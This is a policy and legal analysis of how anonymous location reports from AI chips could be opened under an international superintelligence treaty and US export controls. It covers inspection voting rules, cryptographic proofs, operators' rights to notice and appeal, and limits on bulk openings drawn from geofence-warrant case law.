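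*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes an Executive Council that initially consists of only the United States and China. The Council approves challenge inspections, and its "proactive" decisions require consensus. If approving an inspection counts as proactive, either government could block an inspection of its own sites. Scher and colleagues say they modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that convention the accused state cannot vote, and 31 other Council members must vote against an inspection to block it.

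The treaty may have had to leave out forced inspections, because neither the American nor the Chinese government is likely to sign a treaty that lets the other send inspectors against its will. To compensate, it relies on constant monitoring of declared sites and on each country's own intelligence work. Training runs above a set size would also need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. If the treaty's technical body decided that it could not verify what some chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. This default is much harsher on the operator than any voting rule. However, each Council member could veto the technical body's decisions, so the two strongest powers would escape the default more easily than anyone else.

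*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is closely related and accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that argues for such a ban. Under this draft, a majority of the 15-member Council can approve a challenge inspection based on "credible information" about dangerous AI activities. That information may come from satellites, whistleblowers or anonymous reports to the agency. The accused state must grant access within 24 hours, and in the meantime officials can watch the site and search vehicles that leave it. For less urgent concerns, a state has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it.

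The articles on the Council and on inspections do not bar the accused state from voting. They also set no penalty for abusive requests, although inspectors may not challenge sites in any one country more than 20 times a year. A violator's allies could help use up this limit by requesting inspections of harmless sites. Each request would still need eight votes, so this would work only for a state with many allies on the Council.

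The two drafts also differ on who should see sensitive information. Scher and colleagues would have the technical body share details of declared training runs with the United States and China. Under the draft from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, the agency would keep such details to itself unless it found a violation. It would then give all members enough information to judge for themselves.

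That choice matters more than usual in these treaties because the same draft would let a state take "Protective Actions" against a suspected superintelligence project on "credible evidence", and these could include sabotage or military strikes. Other measures should normally come first, but a government would still be right to worry about a rival learning where its chips are.

In the Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues call this problem the transparency-security tradeoff, because the openness a state needs to prove its compliance may make it less secure. They think satellites and spies can show the broad outlines of a suspected state's investments in chips and power, but that reliably learning what its computers are doing requires its cooperation.

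### What a challenge over a chip report could achieve

Suppose a server near a border times a chip's anonymous report at 0.4 milliseconds, which puts the chip within 60 km. A neighbouring government has satellite pictures of a new building and a heavy power line in that area. It says the report came from an undeclared cluster there and asks for the chip to be unmasked.

If no declared site lies within 60 km, the report already proves most of the accusation. It shows that a registered chip was outside every declared site, without anyone having to unmask it, unless someone copied a chip's key. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes that risk as the main weakness of remote location checks. If there are declared sites within that distance, the report may have come from one of them and the accusation may be groundless.

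In either case, an opening would reveal the chip's registry entry, and therefore the site where the chip is supposed to be, but not its actual location. Inspectors could still go to that site and count the chips that remain.

An opening cannot reveal a cluster built entirely from unregistered chips. A government determined to cheat would probably use such chips or stop its registered ones from reporting. Openings would therefore be more useful for identifying companies that moved chips without their government's knowledge, and for clearing governments that a rival had wrongly accused.

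The treaty body could answer the neighbour's request in three ways.

| Answer | What the challenger learns | What the inspectorate learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the report to the challenger | The chip, its operator and its registered site | The same | The challenger can use the answer for spying or targeting |
| Open it to the inspectorate alone | Whether the inspectorate found a violation | The chip, its operator and its registered site | The challenger has to trust the inspectorate |
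| Prove that the chip belongs to a declared site | Yes or no | Yes or no | A chip can be on the list and still be in the wrong place |

A chip should almost never be unmasked to the challenging state. Before anyone had established a violation, a state that suspected a rival, or pretended to, would learn the facts that the rival most wants to hide.

Opening to the inspectorate is closer to how the IAEA works. The agency may not pass what it learns to any state, though it can give its Board specific information to the extent its work requires. But inspectorates employ people from member states, and governments remember cases in which inspections served as cover for spying. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government. A challenger may also distrust an inspectorate that finds nothing wrong.

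### Proving that a chip belongs to a declared site

The third answer avoids most of this, and it needs only a small extension of the test for a seized chip. As in that test, each report carries the chip's identity $I$ encrypted as $c_1 = g^r$ and $c_2 = I \cdot h^r$, and several opening bodies share the secret that decrypts it. The inspectorate has a list of the identities $S_1, S_2, \dots, S_n$ of all chips at declared sites. For each entry on the list, the opening bodies pick a secret random number $s_i$ and compute

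$$\left(c_1^{\,s_i},\ \left(\frac{c_2}{S_i}\right)^{s_i}\right),$$

which is an encryption of $(I/S_i)^{s_i}$. They shuffle the $n$ results, so that nobody can tell which entry each one came from, and decrypt them together. If the chip is on the list, exactly one result is 1, because $I/S_i = 1$ for that entry. All the others are random values. If no result is 1, the chip is not on the list. Zero-knowledge proofs show that the bodies tested every entry and decrypted correctly, so both governments can check the answer without learning which chip it concerns. For a list of 200,000 chips, a server could probably finish within minutes.

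The list of chips has to predate the report, or a government could answer a challenge by adding the missing chip afterwards. The inspectorate could prevent this by publishing a digital fingerprint of the list every day, which would expose any later change without revealing the contents.

The inspectorate must also choose the list, because a challenger who chose it could ask whether the chip was in the first half of the register, then in the first quarter, and so on. Each answer would halve the possibilities, so 20 questions would identify one chip among a million. The challenger should get one answer for each report, based on a list that the treaty fixes in advance, such as all declared sites in the area where timing places the chip.

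A "yes" is not conclusive, because a state could move 500 chips from a declared site to a secret one 30 km away and they would all still be on the list. To detect this, inspectors could pick chips at random from the list for each declared site and watch each one sign a fresh number there. Checking 22 chips gives about a 90% chance of catching a site that is missing a tenth of its stock.

Privacy also depends on how precise the report is. If only one declared site lies within 60 km, the timing already points to it, whatever the proof conceals. Scher and Thiergart note that location checks could reveal only a chip's general location. A larger reported area would protect a sensitive site better but make a missing chip easier to explain away.

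Harack and colleagues suggest another tool that could do the same job, a data centre that runs privacy-preserving computations and that both rival states have verified. The opening key could stay inside it, and a program that both governments had inspected could check the chip's registered site against the measured distance and print only "consistent" or "not consistent". The data centre could handle more complicated questions than the shuffled list, but both sides would have to trust its hardware, and Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". The shuffled list mostly requires trust in mathematics and in the inspectorate's records.

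### Matching the voting rule to the answer

A yes-or-no proof reveals so little about an innocent state that it could go ahead unless the council blocked it, as challenge inspections do under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The challenger would not have to show its satellite pictures or reveal who had told it about the building, which removes one likely reason states avoid formal challenges. The inspectorate could also run the proof on randomly chosen reports each month, so that a request would look like routine work and nobody would need to make a public accusation.

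A "no" is serious but could have an innocent explanation, such as an unrecorded lawful transfer. The accused state should therefore have a chance to explain before the inspectorate learns the chip's identity, and the 72 hours in the test-ban treaty seem about right. Waiting does little harm to the opening, since the report is already in storage, but it could do serious harm to an inspection, since the state could use those three days to empty the building. If there are signs of this, the inspectorate should be able to watch the roads around the site while it waits.

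Opening the report to the inspectorate should then require a vote in favour, with neither state voting. A "no" and an unconvincing explanation would be much stronger evidence than most challengers could offer at the start, so 30 votes out of 51 might be easier to get than for a bare accusation.

A Council vote would not work if the United States and China were the only members. If neither could vote in a dispute between them, nobody would be left to decide, and if both could, the accused would always refuse. The treaty could instead make the opening automatic if the accused state failed to explain a "no", with a panel of engineers from other countries judging the explanation. Both governments would have to accept that rule before either knew which of them it would affect first.

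## Notice, appeal and remedies for the operator

A company may not know that an authority has unmasked one of its chips, and so may be unable to contest the decision, unless the rules require someone to tell it. A government that faces a treaty challenge at least knows about the accusation and has a chance to explain.

### When to tell the operator

Notice protects an operator best when it comes before an opening, because the operator can object while its name is still secret. *Dendrite* requires companies to try to notify an online critic before unmasking them. US law also gives some email customers a chance to object first. Section 2704 of Title 18, next to the U.S. Code's *§ 2705* on delayed notice, lets a customer ask a court to block certain demands for stored messages before the provider complies. The government must answer under oath, though the judge may read the answer in private.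 The customer loses if there is reason to believe that the inquiry is legitimate and the messages are relevant to it. Investigators can have the provider make a backup copy first, so the challenge does not put the evidence at risk, and stored chip reports would be just as safe if an operator challenged an opening.

Chips and paperwork are easier to move or destroy. An operator that learns BIS wants its name could ship the rest of an order and shred the invoices the next day. Rehman makes a similar point about the Chip Security Act, which specifies only "periodic" inspections. Unless they are random or come at very short notice, companies can move incriminating hardware before the auditors arrive.

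Under the five-flag rule in the running example, about 1,012 chips would cross the threshold in the first month, and 12 of them would be compliant. Giving everyone advance notice for the sake of those 12 would also alert the people behind the 1,000 diverted chips. The warning would do less harm if the diverted chips were already in China, where BIS cannot seize them, but serious harm if half the order were still in a Malaysian warehouse.

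Notice after an opening cannot restore anonymity. It still lets the operator challenge the decision, correct a registry error and ask for deletion.

### How US law limits secrecy

Several US rules let investigators postpone notice.

| Rule | Who approves the delay | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Section 2705(a), with a court order | A judge | Up to 90 days, with extensions of up to 90 days each |
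| Section 2705(a), with a subpoena | A senior investigator or prosecutor, in writing | The same |
| Section 2705(b), a gag order on the provider | A judge | As long as the judge considers appropriate |
| Section 3103a, for search warrants | A judge | 30 days or a later fixed date, with extensions normally limited to 90 days each |

All of them require reason to believe that notice would cause harm. The harms in section 2705 are danger to a person, flight, destruction of evidence, intimidation of witnesses, and otherwise seriously jeopardising an investigation or unduly delaying a trial. Under section 3103a (U.S. Code, *Additional grounds for issuing warrant*, 2020), trial delay alone is not enough. Congress removed that ground in a 2005 act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The USA PATRIOT Act at 20*. The phrase about jeopardising an investigation is probably broad enough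 to cover most chip cases.

Judges rarely refuse requests for delayed-notice search warrants. The U.S. Courts' *Delayed-Notice Search Warrant Report 2023* counts 16,987 requests in the year to September 2023, of which judges denied 73, or about 0.4%. The report also counts 9,328 requests for extensions, so a delay often outlasts its first deadline.

Gag orders stop a third party from telling a customer that the government has demanded their records. In a chip scheme, that third party would be whoever keeps the registry. In December 2023, federal prosecutors in Washington obtained a single gag order that they could attach to any subpoena for user records in one investigation over the next year, as long as they decided that disclosure would do harm. When they attached it to a subpoena for two X users' records, the social media company objected. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in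 Washington, ruled for X in *In re: Sealed Case* (2025) because the statute requires a judge to decide whether disclosure would do harm. The court doubted that any judge could decide this for such a wide range of subpoenas before they were written, since a suspect might be in custody by the time prosecutors sent one.

A magistrate judge had cancelled the order about a year before the appeals court ruled, so X won after the secrecy had ended. Law360's *DC Circ. Gag Order Rulings Reveal A Digital Privacy Paradox* adds that the public may never learn whether judges follow the stricter process.

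A chip authority should decide on secrecy separately for each opening and have it expire automatically, without anyone having to sue. The 30-day limit in section 3103a seems a good default, with an extension only if the requester shows what could still be moved or destroyed. Once inspectors have counted the chips and copied the records, that justification for secrecy is mostly gone. The late notice could follow section 2705, which requires the government to describe the inquiry, say when it requested or received the information, and identify who approved the delay and under which provision.

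### Notifying an operator nobody has identified

For an anonymous report, notice before an opening faces an obvious problem, because nobody knows whom to notify until the authority opens the report.

The authority could open the report in private. The bodies that hold the secret would give the name only to a notice officer, who would work apart from the requester and contact the operator. BIS would learn the name only if the operator's objection failed. This needs no new cryptography, and the officer could take extra care if the operator turned out to be a defence ministry. But the officer would learn the name of every compliant operator whose report was opened, and would be an obvious target for hackers and governments.

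Alternatively, the authority could publish the report's digital fingerprint and invite its sender to object. Operators would have to keep the fingerprints of their own reports, but at 32 bytes each, a year of daily reports from 4,000 chips takes up only about 47 megabytes. However, the company that most needs the warning may be one whose chip was stolen. It would not recognise the fingerprint, because the thief's report never passed through its network.

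Cryptography offers a way around this, which amounts to writing a letter to someone without knowing who they are. Suppose each operator has a secret number $q$ and a public key $Q = g^q$, and the body that registers chips certifies $Q$ for each of the operator's chips. With every report, the chip picks a fresh random number $s$ and attaches

$$u = g^s, \qquad v = Q^s,$$

with a zero-knowledge proof that $Q$ is the certified key. Each pair looks unrelated to every other, so it doesn't reveal the operator. To send a message $m$, the authority picks a random number $k$ and posts $(u^k,\ m \cdot v^k)$ on a public board. Only the operator can compute $(u^k)^q = v^k$ and divide it out to recover $m$. Waters, Felten and Sahai described public keys with this property in 2003. Every operator would have to try its key on each notice, and chips that changed hands would need a new certificate. In return,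 the registered operator could receive notice, and reply through a lawyer, before anyone had opened the report.

Notice still warns a guilty operator. When a judge permits secrecy, an advocate could argue for the unknown operator instead. This has a precedent in the US foreign intelligence court, which since 2015 has been able to appoint outside lawyers in cases that raise new or significant legal questions. An advocate could ask whether other chips slowed down at the same hour, or whether anyone had measured the timing server's false-alarm rate. An advocate would be less useful for finding causes peculiar to one company, because they could not know, for example, that the operator routes its traffic through a distant headquarters.

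An anonymous letter seems the best default when the authority can wait for a reply, with an advocate for the operator in cases where the chips might be moved. The authority could reserve private unmasking for operators that do not answer their letters.

### Challenging the evidence or the scope

An operator that receives notice could object that the evidence was too weak. The reviewer should judge that objection only on the evidence that was on file when the authority approved the opening. If 10 slow replies did not justify an opening in March, finding missing chips in April does not change that. Otherwise the requester could act on weak evidence and use whatever the inspection found to justify the opening. The operator should also be able to obtain the measured error rate of the check that flagged its chip, much as *Florida v. Harris* lets a defendant question a drug dog's reliability.

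An operator objecting to scope would claim that the requester took more than the authority approved. The requester might have opened 30 reports on an approval for one, revealed the chip when the approval covered only the operator's name, or given the name to an office that the approval did not list. Settling these claims depends more on records than on argument. If each approval lists its reports by fingerprint and each key holder logs every decryption, a reviewer can compare the approved reports with the decrypted ones. That comparison would miss decryptions made with a secret copy of the key.

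### Proving that the authority named the right chip

The remaining objection is that the report came from somebody else's chip. An operator should not have to take the authority's word for this. In the ElGamal encryption used for comparing seized chips, a report carries $c_1 = g^r$ and $c_2 = I \cdot h^r$, where $I$ is the chip's identity and $h = g^x$ is the authority's public key. If the authority says that the identity is $I$, it is claiming that

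$$\frac{c_2}{I} = c_1^{\,x}.$$

It can prove the claim without revealing $x$, by a method that Chaum and Pedersen published in 1992:

1. The authority picks a secret random number $w$ and computes $A = g^w$ and $B = c_1^{\,w}$.
2. It runs all the public values, including $A$ and $B$, through a hash function, which turns them into an unpredictable number $e$.
3. It releases $A$, $B$ and $z = w + e\,x$, with the arithmetic done modulo the size of the group.

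Anyone who has the report and the claimed identity can then check that

$$g^z = A \cdot h^e \qquad\text{and}\qquad c_1^{\,z} = B \cdot \left(\frac{c_2}{I}\right)^{e}.$$

Both equations hold if the authority told the truth. If it named another chip, at most one value of $e$ could make both hold for any given $A$ and $B$. The authority cannot choose $e$, which the hash function determines, so a false identification has a negligible chance of passing. If several bodies hold shares of $x$, each can prove its own step in the same way.

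A correct opening proves little if the authority could have forged the report. Good group signatures prevent this by making the identity depend on a secret that only the chip knows. If the identity is $I = g^y$, the zero-knowledge proof in each report shows that the sender knows $y$. The opening authority can learn $I$, but nobody can compute $y$ from $I$ at the sizes in use. This protection, called non-frameability, holds even if the group manager and the opening authority conspire. It fails if the factory generates $y$ and keeps a copy, so the chip has to generate its own secret.

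An operator could still be falsely accused in two ways. A thief may have extracted $y$ from the chip, in which case the opening correctly identifies the key, but someone else used it. An official could also alter the registry to list a stranger's key under the name of a company they dislike. To prevent that, each operator could sign its registry entries on delivery. If the authority could not produce the operator's signature for a chip, the opening would prove nothing against that operator.

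### Secret evidence and cleared advocates

An operator may be unable to answer the evidence if part of it came from a spy or an intercepted call. Under section 2704, a judge can read the government's reasons in private. In the X case, the D.C. Circuit declined to decide whether the lower court was right to rely on evidence that X never saw. But the same court had ruled on access to evidence in *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* (2014), after President Obama ordered a Chinese-owned American company to give up wind farms near a Navy site in Oregon. It held that the company was entitled to see and rebut the unclassified evidence.

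The United Kingdom has used special advocates since 1997. These are security-cleared lawyers who see secret evidence and argue for a person who cannot see it. After seeing it, they generally may not discuss the case with that person without permission, so they cannot ask whether an allegation has an innocent explanation. In *A. and Others v. United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights found that an advocate cannot make up for this unless the person knows the allegations in enough detail to give useful instructions.

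Chip cases should meet that standard more easily than terrorism cases, because the central evidence is machine data. BIS could tell an operator that a chip registered to its Johor site has replied slowly since May 3 and give it the timing records without exposing an informant. The operator could then check its logs and have the chip sign a fresh number. The advocate would handle questions about the rest of the file, such as whether the informant works for a competitor. BIS may object that timing records show smugglers how the checks work, which would justify hiding some server locations but not the dates.

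### Temporary denial orders

Under current export-control law, BIS can act against a company much faster than the company can respond. Its strongest quick measure is the temporary denial order, which bars a company from taking part in US exports. According to the eCFR's *§ 766.24 Temporary denials*, BIS requests the order from its own Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement, who can issue it without hearing from the company.

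BIS must show that the order is necessary in the public interest to prevent an "imminent violation". A violation can be imminent "either in time or in degree of likelihood", so BIS need not know when it will happen. To show that future violations are likely, BIS can point to a past one that was significant, deliberate, covert or likely to recur, rather than technical or negligent. One slow reply does not show whether anyone acted deliberately, so an opened report alone should not satisfy this test. A report combined with false shipping labels probably would.

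A temporary denial order from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lasts up to 180 days. If a generation of chips stays useful for three years, a company that cannot buy any for 180 days misses about a sixth of that time. BIS can renew an order any number of times, and a 2023 rule lets it renew for up to a year where there is a pattern of apparent violations (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023). A 180-day order issued against the Iranian airline Mahan Airways in March 2008 was still in force in 2024, when BIS renewed it again.

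The company has more opportunity to respond to a renewal than to the first order. BIS must file its renewal request at least 20 days before the order expires and normally deliver a copy to the company. The company's written opposition is due seven days before expiry, so it may have only 13 days to prepare one. It can demand a hearing, which ordinarily consists of oral argument without exchange of documents. Firms that BIS names as "related persons" cannot oppose a renewal, though they can appeal.

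The company can also appeal at any time on the ground that the evidence does not support the order, but the order stays in force during the appeal. An administrative law judge has 10 working days to make a recommendation, and the Under Secretary, who heads BIS, has five more to decide, which is faster than most court proceedings. The Under Secretary can uphold the order only if there is "reason to believe" that it is needed, but that is a low standard, and a BIS official again makes the final decision.

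Temporary denial orders are also public, because BIS wants other companies to stop dealing with the target. If BIS used an opened report to obtain one, the operator's name, previously known to only two agents, would become public within days. A chip law should therefore require a separate decision before BIS publishes any name it learned from an opening.

### The limits on court review

Section 1762 of the Export Control Reform Act weakens an operator's position more than the denial-order rules do. The section, codified at 50 U.S.C. § 4821 (*Administrative procedure*, 2024), exempts most functions under the Act from the general statute on how US agencies make decisions and how courts review them. One of its two exceptions preserves a formal hearing before BIS imposes a civil penalty.

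Courts provide little review when the Commerce Department puts a company on the Entity List, which names foreign parties that generally cannot receive US exports. In 2020 the department listed Changji Esquel, a company with a spinning mill in Xinjiang, and accused it of using forced labour. Changji denied this and sued. In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022), the D.C. Circuit explained that the company could argue only that Commerce had acted *ultra vires*, or beyond its legal powers. To win, a company must show that the agency plainly violated a "clear and mandatory" prohibition in the statute. An ordinary mistake about the facts or the law is not enough. The court quoted an earlier description of such a claim as "essentially a Hail Mary pass", or a desperate last attempt, and Changji lost its request for an injunction. The ruling did not address its separate claim that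 Commerce had denied it due process.

Commerce's regulation allows a listing only on "specific and articulable facts" that give reasonable cause to believe a party is involved in harmful activity. That is close to the standard suggested earlier for revealing a chip's operator. But the court doubted that a company could use an ultra vires claim to enforce an agency's regulations. An evidence threshold for opening reports would therefore give operators little protection if BIS wrote it into a regulation. Congress would have to put it in the statute, in words such as "the Secretary may not open a report unless".

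Moloney (2025), a law-review comment, supports preserving BIS's authority to make listings but finds that they often lack transparency, take a long time and receive limited court review.

The U.S. House of Representatives' June 2026 chip amendment would apply section 1762 to its own tracking rules "in the same manner and to the same extent". If a later rule under that law let BIS open anonymous reports, an operator would have to meet the same test as Changji. The amendment would also adopt section 1761(h), which exempts much of the information companies give BIS from public records requests. That would help operators by hiding registry data from competitors, but it would also make it harder for journalists and researchers to find out how often BIS was wrong.

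Congress may still change these provisions in the final defence bill. A chip law could avoid the problem by giving a court the power to open reports, or by adding a right to ordinary review of this one decision. Constitutional claims would probably survive in any case, because the Supreme Court held in *Webster v. Doe* (1988) that Congress must make any intent to exclude them very clear.

### Operators outside the United States

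Foreign operators may have no constitutional claim. In *National Council of Resistance of Iran v. Department of State* (2001), the D.C. Circuit held that a foreign group with an office and a bank account in Washington was entitled to due process before the government listed it as a terrorist organisation. A year later, the same court rejected a claim by Irish groups that had shown neither property nor a presence in the United States. A Malaysian cloud company with a US subsidiary might therefore have a due process claim, while one that only buys American chips through a reseller probably would not.

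The chip amendment would cover only chips abroad, so it would operate mainly where these rights are weakest. A company running the same chips in Virginia would face no tracking requirement under it. An American cloud company with a data centre in Johor would have full constitutional rights but the same narrow route to court review as everyone else.

Distance also leaves an operator less time to appeal. The denial-order rules let a company outside the United States name a local agent to receive requests to renew an order. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Renewing Temporary Denial of Export Privileges* (2024) records that BIS sent the Venezuelan cargo airline Emtrasur a copy of its December 2023 request for another renewal against the airline. A chip registry could ask every operator to name such an agent at registration, before any dispute.

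BIS could also write a right of appeal into export licences, or the United States could agree with countries such as Malaysia to set up an independent tribunal. Either would serve the government's interests, because a foreign operator that expects no hearing has more reason to buy chips that do not report.

### Remedies

The Clipper chip scheme had careful procedures but no remedies. In 1993, the US government proposed this encryption chip for telephones and planned to split a copy of each chip's key between two escrow agents. One agent was a Treasury computer division, which Harris (1994), testifying for the Justice Department, described as separate from the Treasury's law enforcement agencies.

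The U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorization Procedures for Release of Encryption Key Components* (1994) required investigators to certify the chip's number, the legal authorisation for the wiretap and the date it would end. Both escrow agents kept a copy of the certificate. Investigators had to give up the ability to decrypt when the surveillance ended, and the department had to check that they did. (For wiretaps by state police, the procedures said only that it "may" check.)

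The same document states that the procedures create no substantive rights for the people under surveillance, and that violating them is not grounds for excluding evidence "lawfully acquired". Wiretap law still required notice after surveillance ended and let defendants exclude unlawful recordings. But if agents had kept a chip's key for a year after a lawful wiretap, the target could not have used that to challenge the recordings. A chip authority that copied this clause would leave the government to police its own compliance with every limit on openings.

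Excluding evidence would be the most direct remedy. Most openings will never reach a court, so the exclusion rule should cover licensing decisions and denial orders as well as trials. It should also cover any leads that came from the name.

Deletion is harder to verify, because nobody can prove that no copy remains. The requester could swear that it has deleted the name and accept spot checks. The authority could keep a sealed record so that the operator can still prove later what happened.

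Whether a new chip identity helps depends on what BIS learned. If BIS learned only which chip signed one report, it still could not recognise the chip's other reports without the opening secret, except any that share a linking token. If it received a tracing value, it could recognise all the chip's reports, past and future, so the chip should generate a new secret and register again. It should do so on the same day as a few thousand other chips, because otherwise anyone watching the register could match the identity that disappeared to the one that arrived. The chip's old reports would remain exposed, so the authority should delete those as well.

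US law on stored communications offers a starting point for compensation. Under section 2707 of Title 18, customers can recover at least $1,000 for knowing or intentional violations, plus legal fees and sometimes punitive damages. Section 2707 excludes claims against the United States, but section 2712 allows some suits against the government for wilful violations. Neither section would compensate an operator whose report the authority opened in good faith because of a cable fault.

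A chip law could instead require the requester to pay the operator a fixed sum from its own budget for every opening that turns out to involve a compliant chip, regardless of fault. At $1,000 each, opening every flagged report in the running example would cost BIS about $10 million a day. Waiting for five flags would reduce that to about $12,000 a month. The payment would give an agency a reason to collect more evidence even if nobody appealed, but it would not really compensate a defence ministry whose hidden site had become known to a rival.

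## Preventing bulk openings and fishing expeditions

Appeals and fixed payments deal with one wrong opening at a time. They would do little to stop an agency that opened 10,000 reports at once, or that opened a few reports just to see who was behind them.

A fishing expedition here means opening reports to find a suspect when nobody has yet tied a suspect to them. The suspect can be unidentified, as when one token has collected five slow replies in a month and the authority suspects the chip behind it without knowing which chip it is. But suppose BIS hears that somebody near Johor is selling chips to China, doesn't know who, and asks to open every report the Johor server received last night. BIS would be fishing, because nothing connects any particular report with the sale. The request would also be a bulk opening, because most of the chips behind the reports would be under no individual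 suspicion.

### Phones near a bank robbery

US police make a similar request when they know where a crime happened but not who committed it. They draw a "geofence" around an area and get a warrant that requires a technology company to hand over data about the phones in that area. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016 and more than 11,000 in 2020, according to the Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026).

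On May 20, 2019, a man with a gun took $195,000 from a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. Witnesses and cameras showed only that he had apparently been talking on a phone as he approached. In June, police obtained a warrant for Google's Location History, a service that recorded a user's position about every two minutes, to within about 20 metres. The search had three steps:

1. Google supplied anonymous records for every account with a phone within 150 metres of the credit union in the hour around the robbery. There were 19.
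2. The police chose nine of these, and Google supplied two hours of their movements, inside and outside the circle, still without names.
3. The police chose three of the nine, and Google named them.

One of the three was Okello Chatrie, whose phone had entered the area about ten minutes before the robbery and left for a residential district immediately afterwards.

On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 that the police conducted a Fourth Amendment search when they acquired Chatrie's records. The government had argued that two hours of movements reveal little and that Chatrie had chosen to share them with Google. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five justices, rejected both arguments. She reasoned that a single visit to a psychiatrist or a defence lawyer can be private, and that the police could pick any two hours from a complete record of the past. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the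 result, but on the ground that the records were Chatrie's property.

The Court left the lawfulness of the search to the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, which was to determine whether the warrant met the requirements of probable cause and particularity (specifying exactly what officers may search or seize) at each step. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, would have held that at least the last two steps failed, because the police chose whom to look at more closely without going back to a magistrate. The police had first asked for the extra data and the names of all 19 users, and narrowed their requests only because Google insisted. Even among the nine, three users' records showed trips to or from homes, a school and a hospital.

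NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) points out that nobody yet knows whether it is possible to draft a valid geofence warrant.

### The Fifth Circuit's ban

In *United States v. Smith* (2024), the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held that geofence warrants are general warrants, which the Fourth Amendment prohibits. Three men had robbed a postal driver of $60,706 in Mississippi in 2018. Nine months later, postal inspectors still had no suspects and obtained a geofence warrant covering one hour around the post office. The warrant required Google to search all 592 million accounts that used Location History, and Google found three that matched. The inspectors then demanded the names behind all three without returning to a judge, although the warrant had called for "further legal process". Two of the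 accounts belonged to men whom a jury later convicted, and the third had no connection to the investigation.

The court held that geofence warrants are general warrants, like those that let British officers in colonial America search wherever they liked. It objected mainly that such a warrant sets off a search of everybody's records without describing any suspect. But it let the convictions stand because the inspectors had relied on the warrant in good faith.

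Kerr (2024) called the ruling "astonishing" in *The Fifth Circuit Shuts Down Geofence Warrants—and Maybe a Lot More*, and WilmerHale's *The Impact and Future of the Fifth Circuit's New Hard-Line Stance* (2024) warned that a broad reading could reach many other common police searches. *Chatrie* supports the Fifth Circuit's view that obtaining the records is a search, but leaves open whether every such warrant is a general warrant. Courts also disagree about whether police need a warrant to ask who searched for particular words online. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, Colorado's highest court required one and Pennsylvania's did not.

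### What carries over to chips run by companies

An anonymous chip report resembles the records from the first step in *Chatrie*, since both give a time and a position without a name. Opening the report corresponds to the last step.

The holding itself probably does not protect chip operators. The Court was worried about devices that follow their owners into homes and doctors' offices, whereas a chip stays in its rack. Google's users kept Location History partly as a personal journal, while operators would send reports to a regulator because the law required it. Justice Samuel Alito's dissent cites *Burger*, the junkyard case, which the majority did not discuss.

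The Fifth Circuit's objection applies only to some chip searches. A regulator looking for slow replies reads what the reports already show, so in the running example it learns nothing about who sent the other 989,110 reports that day. The objection is stronger if the authority tests every stored report against a list of chips, because that test involves everyone's encrypted identities. But if the authority uses the test to find the reports of one seized chip, it at least starts with a suspect.

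The practical lessons carry over better. Sixteen of the 19 people near the credit union stayed anonymous only because a company resisted the police. A regulator that stored the reports and also held the opening secret would face no such resistance. Stored reports would also let an agency search any past day, as Google's records did. The Fifth Circuit also said that people can often re-identify anonymous location data by comparing it with other records. A chip in the only data centre in a district would be easy to identify this way.

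The court also describes the case of Jorge Molina, whom Arizona police jailed for six days on suspicion of murder because of Google location data. Molina's stepfather, whom police later arrested for the killing, had been using an old phone that was still logged in to Molina's account. A data centre that sold a chip could be wrongly suspected in a similar way if the registry still listed it as the owner.

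### Opening a whole day's flags

The timing check in the running example flags 900 diverted chips and 9,990 compliant ones in a day. An agency could argue that it has far more than probable cause to open all 10,890 reports, because some of them almost certainly came from diverted chips.

The legal scholar Stephen Henderson, whom the Fifth Circuit quotes, called this understanding of probable cause "absurd", because it means that investigators do better by asking for more people's records. If 8.3% of flagged chips are diverted, the chance that a request for $n$ flagged reports includes at least one diverted chip is

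$$1 - 0.917^{\,n}.$$

| Flagged reports in the request | Chance that at least one chip is diverted | Compliant chips exposed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 0.9 |
| 10 | 58% | 9 |
| 27 | 90% | 25 |
| 100 | more than 99.9% | 92 |

Even without any flags, an agency could request about 2,300 reports at random and have a 90% chance of including a diverted chip. The authority should therefore apply its evidence threshold to each report in a request, never to the request as a whole.

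An agency that opened every flag for 30 days would expose about 260,000 compliant chips, compared with 12 if it waited for five flags from the same chip. Opening every flag for even one day would also let anyone with the results estimate the size of each operator's fleet. If false alarms occur at random among compliant chips, one day's flags include a random 1% sample of every fleet. An operator with 20,000 chips would appear about 200 times, and multiplying by 100 would usually give an estimate within 14% of the true number. In practice the estimate would be rougher, because false alarms tend to cluster at particular sites.

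### How narrow requests add up

An agency could build a similar picture of one company with requests that each look modest. Suppose a company runs 4,000 chips at four sites, and the smallest site holds 5% of them. BIS opens one of the company's reports each week, on evidence that meets the threshold every time. If the flagged chips are spread evenly over the fleet, BIS has a 90% chance of finding the smallest site within 45 weeks, and by then it will know roughly how the company divides its chips among the others. With monthly tokens, the linked reports may also show when a new site began running.

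The registry could make this worse by numbering each operator's chips in order. In the Second World War, Allied statisticians estimated German tank production from the serial numbers on captured tanks. If an agency has seen $k$ numbers and the highest is $m$, the best simple estimate of the total is

$$m\left(1 + \frac{1}{k}\right) - 1.$$

If the highest of ten registry numbers is 3,700, the estimated fleet size is 4,069. For a fleet of 4,000, ten openings would typically give an estimate within about 10% of the true size. Random registry numbers would prevent this kind of estimate.

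Limiting the size of each request does not help, because an agency can file another. The Supreme Court raised a similar problem when it refused to let police have a few hours of location data without a warrant. It asked whether, under a six-hour limit, an officer could request 6 a.m. to noon and then 12:30 to 6:30 p.m., and whether federal and state investigators would each get their own allowance.

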